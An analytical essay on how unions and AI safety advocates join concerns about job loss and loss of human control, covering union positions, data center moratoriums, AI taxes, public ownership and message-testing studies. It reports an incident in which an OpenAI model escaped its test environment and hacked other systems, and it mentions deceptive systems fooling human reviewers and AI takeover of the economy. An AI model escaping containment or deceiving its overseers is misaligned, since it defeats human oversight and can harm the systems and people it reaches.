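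Don Slaiman, political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, wrote in the New York Times in August that people should support data centers if they want to keep streaming movies, banking online and talking to chatbots. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the Guardian in September that labor must unite against building data centers because of the technology they make possible.

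Each official took the side that suited his members. Slaiman's members build data centers, while Turner's do the kind of office work that Drago and Laine expect AI to replace first. Turner's appeal for unity rests on a version of the linking argument's second claim, since it asks electricians to give up work today to protect other people's jobs. But nothing in Mills Rodrigo's account of the dispute suggests that Turner thinks those job losses would lead to humanity losing control.

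A union could accept the linking argument and still take the construction work. Suppose a data center pays a local union's members $10 million in wages, and the AI it runs eventually costs workers across the country $50 million. If the local's members bear 1% of that loss, they lose $500,000 and are still $9.5 million ahead. They have even more reason to take the contract if another crew would otherwise build the data center. The companies in the layoff model face the same problem when each gains by replacing workers at the others' expense.

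A moratorium would solve that problem by stopping every crew at once. A building union that feared for labor's future but felt trapped by competition might therefore support one, perhaps in exchange for other public construction work. The building trades' opposition to moratoriums is better evidence that the linking argument has not persuaded them, although they might accept the argument and still care more about their members' next few years of work.

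The AFL-CIO has to keep both sides together. At the June convention, state federation leaders made clear they did not support the data center moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts federation, argued that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities need them. In its resolution on AI and jobs, the AFL-CIO promises to stop technology billionaires from recklessly releasing dangerous products. Later in the resolution, it asks for faster permits and more electricity, which would also help those billionaires build data centers.

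Jamie Brown, president of National Nurses United, was much harsher at the convention, telling delegates that the billionaires promoting AI had "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us." The resolution still passed easily, because it asked for rules on how employers use AI and left electricians free to build the computers that run it.

The AFT criticizes AI companies but also works with them. Its National Academy for AI Instruction trains teachers to use AI and aims to reach 400,000 of them. According to the World Socialist Web Site, Microsoft is providing $12.5 million of the academy's five-year budget, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000. Weingarten argues that AI is "here to stay" and that she has a duty to help teachers shape how schools use it.

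Some members object to the union's approach. In *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten*, DeAngelis (2025) and another New York chapter leader complained that the academy had begun with little input from ordinary members. The dispute extends beyond teachers. Arria (2026) reported in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that rank-and-file workers were pushing back against union leaders who embraced AI.

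In September 2026, the AFT, its New York City affiliate and Microsoft announced a safety and privacy standard for schools. AFT (2026) described the protections as legally enforceable and said they followed months of intense negotiation. The World Socialist Web Site says the agreement stops Microsoft from training AI on student and teacher data, but excludes general products such as Copilot and Teams, which schools use every day. The site also says school districts must ask for the protections, which expire after two years. If this description is right, the union won less than its announcement suggested.

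The deal does show the AFT using its current leverage. Microsoft wants teachers to use its products, so it has a reason to negotiate with their union. It would lose that reason if schools could teach without teachers, but the agreement is about children's data in the meantime.

A union can work with AI companies on classroom tools and still want them to stop building more dangerous systems. Weingarten makes this distinction in her December essay, saying a pause would not mean walking away from companies that accept binding safeguards. But Mills Rodrigo reports that over the summer Weingarten opposed a national moratorium on data center construction, even though she had appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled legislation for one.

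Mills Rodrigo points out that workers also have a financial stake in the AI industry's success, whatever position their unions take, because AI companies make up so much of the stock market's value. In September, the AFT asked the Treasury to investigate the risk to its members' retirement savings. A sharp slowdown in AI might protect a teacher's job but shrink her pension fund.

### What a signature shows

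Unions widely accept that AI eliminates jobs, except where their members gain work from building it. They also accept that employers use AI to weaken workers, but their concern is usually surveillance and bargaining rights. The AFT connects workers' weakness with a weaker democracy, and Weingarten personally accepts that humanity could lose control of AI. None of these texts includes the claim on which the linking argument depends, that humanity could lose control because workers have lost their leverage.

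A union's signature on the declaration is weak evidence that it believes the linking argument. If 20 out of 100 unions believed the argument and 90% of them signed, 18 believers would sign. If 70% of the other 80 also signed, because they wanted AI rules or useful allies, they would add 56 signatures. Only about 24% of the signers would then believe the argument, barely more than the 20% of all unions.

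A union's decision would be stronger evidence that it believes the argument if the union had to give something up. As an invented example, suppose 20% of the believers would give up construction contracts to support a ban on superintelligence, but only 1% of the others would. Among the same 100 unions, that would be 4 of the 20 believers and, on average, 0.8 of the 80 others, so about 83% of the unions that gave up contracts would believe the argument. No union in the record has yet made such a sacrifice.

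Weingarten's call for a pause is the nearest thing to one. It goes against the interests of OpenAI and Anthropic, which help fund her union's academy, so it is stronger evidence of what she believes than the AFT's support for the declaration. But it is evidence that she fears losing control of AI, and she could fear that without believing that job loss contributes to it.

The Teamsters are closer to defending the kind of power the linking argument is about. They want to require a human "safety operator" in every self-driving truck and taxi. As Bomey reports, Teamsters vice president Peter Finn says the point of a robotaxi is "to get rid of the driver," at the expense of public safety. Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, thinks the union's campaign is misguided and says trucking is a dangerous job with many health problems.

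If the law required a person in every truck, a strike could still stop freight even after software could do all the driving. The law would preserve the structural power that operators would otherwise lose to automation, and Whittlestone proposed keeping people in certain jobs for much the same reason. The Teamsters defend the rule as protection for jobs and the public, so their support doesn't show that they accept her reason. A union that did accept it might offer to take lower pay in exchange for keeping its members in the cab.

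## Whether joining the two concerns distorts them

Joining the two concerns distorts them only if it leads people to a false belief about one of them or to policies that fail to address it. Someone who came to think that AI could escape human control only after years of mass unemployment would be wrong about catastrophic risk, and someone who expected generous severance pay to make an escape less likely would be relying on a policy that doesn't reduce that risk. But a union can support a pause on AI research to protect its members' jobs, and a safety group can support that union's contract demands out of fear for humanity, without misunderstanding either concern. Paying more attention to one concern than before isn't a distortion either, since it may deserve more.

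### What each policy would protect

Eight policies come up often when unions and safety advocates discuss AI. Most of them help with one or two problems and do little about the rest.

| Policy | Jobs | People's leverage | Sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining rights over AI at work | Yes, where unions are strong | Yes, while employers need workers | No, except perhaps inside AI companies |
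| Required human review | Some, mainly the reviewers' own | Yes, if reviewers can really refuse | A little, but a deceptive system could fool them |
| Taxes on AI use | Some, if employers pay them | Unclear, since the state comes to rely on AI revenue | Very little |
| Income support | No | A little, since people can hold out for better terms | No |
| Public stake in AI companies | No | Only if citizens control how the state uses it | Only if the state insists on caution |
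| Limits on data centers | Slow the loss of office jobs but cost construction jobs | Delay its loss | Delay the danger, unless building moves abroad |
| Safety tests before release | No | No | Yes, if they catch the danger before a company uses the system itself |
| Ban on superintelligence | Only from the systems it stops | Preserves some | Yes, if countries enforce it |

A ban on superintelligence comes closest to addressing every concern, but AI far below that level could still replace most insurance clerks. Legally required human review does more for people's leverage than for employment, because a few reviewers could stop a lot of work by withholding approval.

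Safety tests might speed up job loss. An insurer that doesn't trust its claims software has to keep clerks to check it, and if testing made the software reliable, the insurer could let the clerks go. That is no reason to oppose the tests, but a union would be mistaken to support them as a way to protect jobs.

### Taxes on AI use

Politicians have many AI taxes to choose from. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists options for local, state and federal governments, including taxes on data centers, chips, personal data and automation. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressive proposals that range from a tax on the energy data centers use to a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes and generates. AI companies usually charge customers by the token.

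Irwin, Wu and Barez make the most detailed case for a token tax. The AI company would pay the government a percentage of what each customer spends on tokens. Each government would collect the tax on sales to customers in its own country, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue. Because an AI company could underreport its tokens, the cloud company that runs its models would check the count. If that failed, officials would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems with the first two methods. A business could also avoid these checks by running a freely available model on its own computers.

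The tax has a more basic problem as a way to protect jobs. Irwin and colleagues would apply it only to final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another. Taken literally, this would exempt an insurer that buys software to replace its clerks.

Even without the exemption, the tax might change little. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 and pays $10,000 of it in tax, and software can do her job with $2,000 worth of tokens a year. A 10% tax on those tokens would raise $200. The rate would have to be 500% to make up for the clerk's lost taxes, and her employer would still save $38,000 a year by replacing her. If the price of tokens then halved, the same rate would raise half as much.

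*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the token tax with other ways of sharing the gains and finds it the least effective in the long run. In the paper's model, production needs physical capital, such as computers and robots, as well as thinking, which people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the thinking, thinking becomes plentiful while hardware stays scarce, so nearly all income goes to hardware owners. A tax on AI services would then apply to a shrinking part of the economy. This result depends on AI services becoming cheap relative to hardware. If a few companies kept the price of AI services high, a token tax could remain useful for longer.

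A token tax would do almost nothing about sudden loss of control, because a company that tests a dangerous system in its own lab has no customer to bill. But how a government spends the revenue could affect people's leverage. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a proposal in Congress to spend it on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. Child care workers on the public payroll can strike, unlike people living on a monthly payment, but a strike has less effect if the parents have no jobs to go to.

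### Public ownership and union-run benefits

Growiec and colleagues prefer giving everyone a share of capital that they can't sell, or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and grows with the capital. Similarly, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The fund would pay dividends and help finance housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

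AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler was doubtful about public equity in AI companies when Mueller, a reporter for the news site Semafor, asked her about it in June 2026. President Trump had suggested that AI companies might give equity to the federal government. Shuler replied that similar Trump schemes in other industries "seem to never manifest," and that public equity had not been labor's vision of a better economy. She agreed when Mueller suggested that what mattered was how companies made their returns. The AFL-CIO had taken no formal position, and Shuler's distrust of Trump may not extend to the Sanders bill.

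Her preference makes sense if the aim is to preserve leverage. A dividend gives people money, but workers who can bargain over AI can also influence how their employer uses it. A large public stake could give people influence too, if the shares carried votes and the government cast them as citizens wished.

Public ownership of AI companies could raise or lower catastrophic risk. If delaying a risky system cost a company $10 billion in profit that it would have paid out, a public fund with half the shares would lose $5 billion that the government might already have promised for housing. But because the public would also suffer most of the damage if the system got out of control, a public owner has more reason for caution than a private one, as long as it looks beyond next year's dividend.

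*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes income support that would also strengthen unions. American states now run unemployment insurance. Under the proposal, people who lost their jobs could choose a fund run by a union or another certified worker organization, which would pay their benefits, help them find work and offer retraining. Employer and worker contributions and federal subsidies would pay for it. The funds would bring unions into contact with people they rarely reach. In a poll, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it.

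The proposal addresses one weakness of ordinary benefits, which is that a laid-off clerk paid by the state may lose touch with her union. If the union pays her instead, she still has an organization that can call her to a meeting or a protest. This gives her associational power, but she still has no work to withhold.

The funds would also struggle if the linking argument's prediction came true. Suppose a fund has 100 members, and the 90 with jobs bring in $1,000 each. It can pay the other 10 members $9,000 each. If AI leaves 40 members without work, the remaining 60 bring in $60,000, or $1,500 for each unemployed member. Federal subsidies would have to cover the shortfall, and the unions would then depend on the government. Solidarity insurance is better suited to a period when people lose jobs but most can find others.

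### The settlement problem

A government could pay displaced workers enough to end their opposition to AI while doing nothing about their lost leverage or about catastrophic risk. If AI is very productive, this would be cheap. In the earlier example, the economy grows from 100 units of output, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, to 400 units. If AI did all the work and the owners received all 400 units, a 20% tax would raise 80 for the former workers, a third more than they used to earn, and leave the owners with 320.

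Both groups would be richer, and the owners would much rather give up 80 units than accept a halt to AI that left them with 40. A union that had joined the campaign to protect its members' incomes could reasonably conclude that it had achieved its goal. But AI companies could go on developing systems that nobody knew how to control, and the chance of catastrophe would be as high as before.

The former workers would also have to trust the government to keep paying. Even a 5% chance of a large cut each year would make one more likely than not within 14 years. Voters could punish a government that made such a cut, so the settlement's safety would depend on whether votes can replace economic leverage.

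Some workers might refuse the money. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a survey in which 37.5% of respondents believed that AI replaces workers and benefits only firms. They favored policies that preserve existing jobs and slow the technology down, such as taxing and regulating AI. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others that showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Both findings suggest that people want more than compensation. But participants were only stating preferences, and none had to turn down an income higher than their old salary.

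The settlement problem comes more from joining the two campaigns than from the linking argument itself. A worker who believes the argument has a reason to reject a settlement that offers only money, because she expects to lose the power to defend that money, while a worker who joined because AI threatened her salary has no such reason. Campaigners who recruit people angry about layoffs without making the argument are therefore more likely to lose supporters to a settlement. That includes Sterri and Skjelbred, whose plan to let layoffs build pressure for a research ban depends on workers still demanding the ban once they are offered an income.

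One protection would be to put the payments and the limits on AI in the same law. Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan by Larsen and others that links the two. Countries would cap the total production of computing hardware and robots, sell permits up to that cap, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend, so the payments would depend on the cap.

Even this plan could give citizens a reason to loosen the limit. If the government sold 100 permits at $10 each, it would have $1,000 to distribute. If it sold 150 and the price fell only to $8, it would have $1,200. Voters who cared only about the dividend would want the higher limit, whatever safety researchers thought of it.

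### How labor's concerns could suffer

A clerk who loses her job has rent to pay whether or not humanity later loses control of AI. Campaigners who see her layoff mainly as a symptom of human disempowerment may focus on rules for future systems and neglect the benefits she needs this month. Someone who relied only on the argument linking job loss to disempowerment could also overlook workplace surveillance, which can weaken workers whom employers still need, as it did with truck drivers.

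But taking the argument seriously should make present bargaining more urgent. A union that expects its strikes to lose their force within ten years has a strong reason to seek lasting rights now. If bargaining were neglected, it would be because campaigners have limited time and money and may find extinction more important than a contract at one insurance company.

Critics of AI safety have made a broader version of this complaint for years, saying that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI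 as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much impact they would have.

The headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, they increased people's rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. The result most favorable to the critics came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate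 harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. This drop fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not find one. In every group, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about lost jobs, which were among the immediate harms that worried them most. But even if people can worry about both problems at once, a union can't spend the same money on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments leave open how talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*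 goes too far when it treats the experiments as proof that the complaint about distraction is untrue.

Hoes and Gilardi also did not test the linking argument. Their participants read about either catastrophe or immediate harms, and no group read that one leads to the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that distraction from present harms is most plausible when people speak abstractly about future systems and openly play down those harms. The linking argument at least begins with a harm people already recognize.

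Presenting job loss as certain is a more serious danger. Labor writers complain that it weakens workers in negotiations, and some experimental evidence suggests that it could also discourage people from political action. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace human labor, and others that it would create jobs. Those who read about replacement expressed less trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the future of AI. If a campaign based on the linking argument had this effect, it would make people less inclined to use the political power it warned they were about to lose.

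The comparison had no group that read nothing, so it does not show which message made the difference. Reading about new jobs may have made people more hopeful and more willing to take part. But a hopeful message can also reduce political action. Battiston and colleagues, who did include a group that read nothing, found that optimistic and balanced statements about AI lowered people's willingness to sign a petition by about 3 percentage points.

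Whether campaigners present the future as open to change may matter more than how bad they make it sound. In the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, Granulo recommends telling people that AI's effect on work is not predetermined and that democratic choices can change it. The linking argument fits that advice, since people who still have leverage can use it. The Seismic Foundation, which tested messages about AI with the Centre for Future Generations, found in focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. An argument about everyone's leverage may give them a reason to act together.

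### How concern about catastrophe could suffer

The linking argument could also lead people to watch the wrong warning signs. It draws attention to employment, tax revenue and income, but a sudden loss of control might not show up in any of them.

Economic figures could also mislead people about slow disempowerment. Growiec and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems own a growing share of the world's capital while people live in a stagnant economy. Inequality among people might then fall, because people would no longer own the fastest-growing fortunes. A campaign that measured success by the gap between rich and poor would record progress while humanity lost control of the economy. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of taxes and dividends assumes AI does not take over, so it cannot show that any of those policies would prevent a takeover.

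Campaigners hope that people who worry about jobs will come to worry about catastrophe too. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the consultancy's tests of a message of this kind on conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. The message began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation. The July version supported the part on catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

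For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks then seemed much more plausible to them. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, and Engagious changed other parts of the message at the same time. Still, hearing about jobs first did not persuade the July conservatives that AI could get out of control, while a real example seemed to persuade the August groups.

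The July participants supported the proposed regulations, including government testing and an emergency off-switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Safety advocates who want only those rules may therefore not need to persuade anyone that job loss leads to disempowerment. They would need deeper agreement for a more demanding measure such as a long ban, because supporters would have to defend it when AI companies offered them something else.

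Safety advocates could also lose credibility if mass layoffs do not come. In a March 2024 experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, some Americans read that AI capable of replacing workers from software engineers to nurses would arrive in 2026, while others read 2030 or 2060. The dates made little difference, and the researchers called people's beliefs about automation "stubborn." A campaign that had warned of such AI arriving in 2026 would probably have persuaded few people and would now have to explain why American payroll data show no widespread displacement.

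If mass layoffs didn't happen, people might dismiss the danger of sudden loss of control as well. That would be a mistake, because that danger never depended on layoffs, but an understandable one if campaigners had presented the two as stages of one process. People could also be misled if millions lost their jobs and governments supported them well. The public might then think that society had survived the AI crisis when it had dealt only with the lost income.

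None of these experiments tested the linking argument itself. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to read a warning about jobs, a warning about loss of control, both warnings side by side, or both warnings joined by the claim about leverage, then asking everyone how likely a sudden loss of control would be if unemployment stayed low. If people gave lower answers after reading the joined version than after reading the warnings side by side, the argument would be distorting their view of the risk. The researchers could also ask each person to choose between a generous income for displaced workers and a smaller one with strict limits on AI development, to see whether the argument makes people less willing to give up those limits for money.
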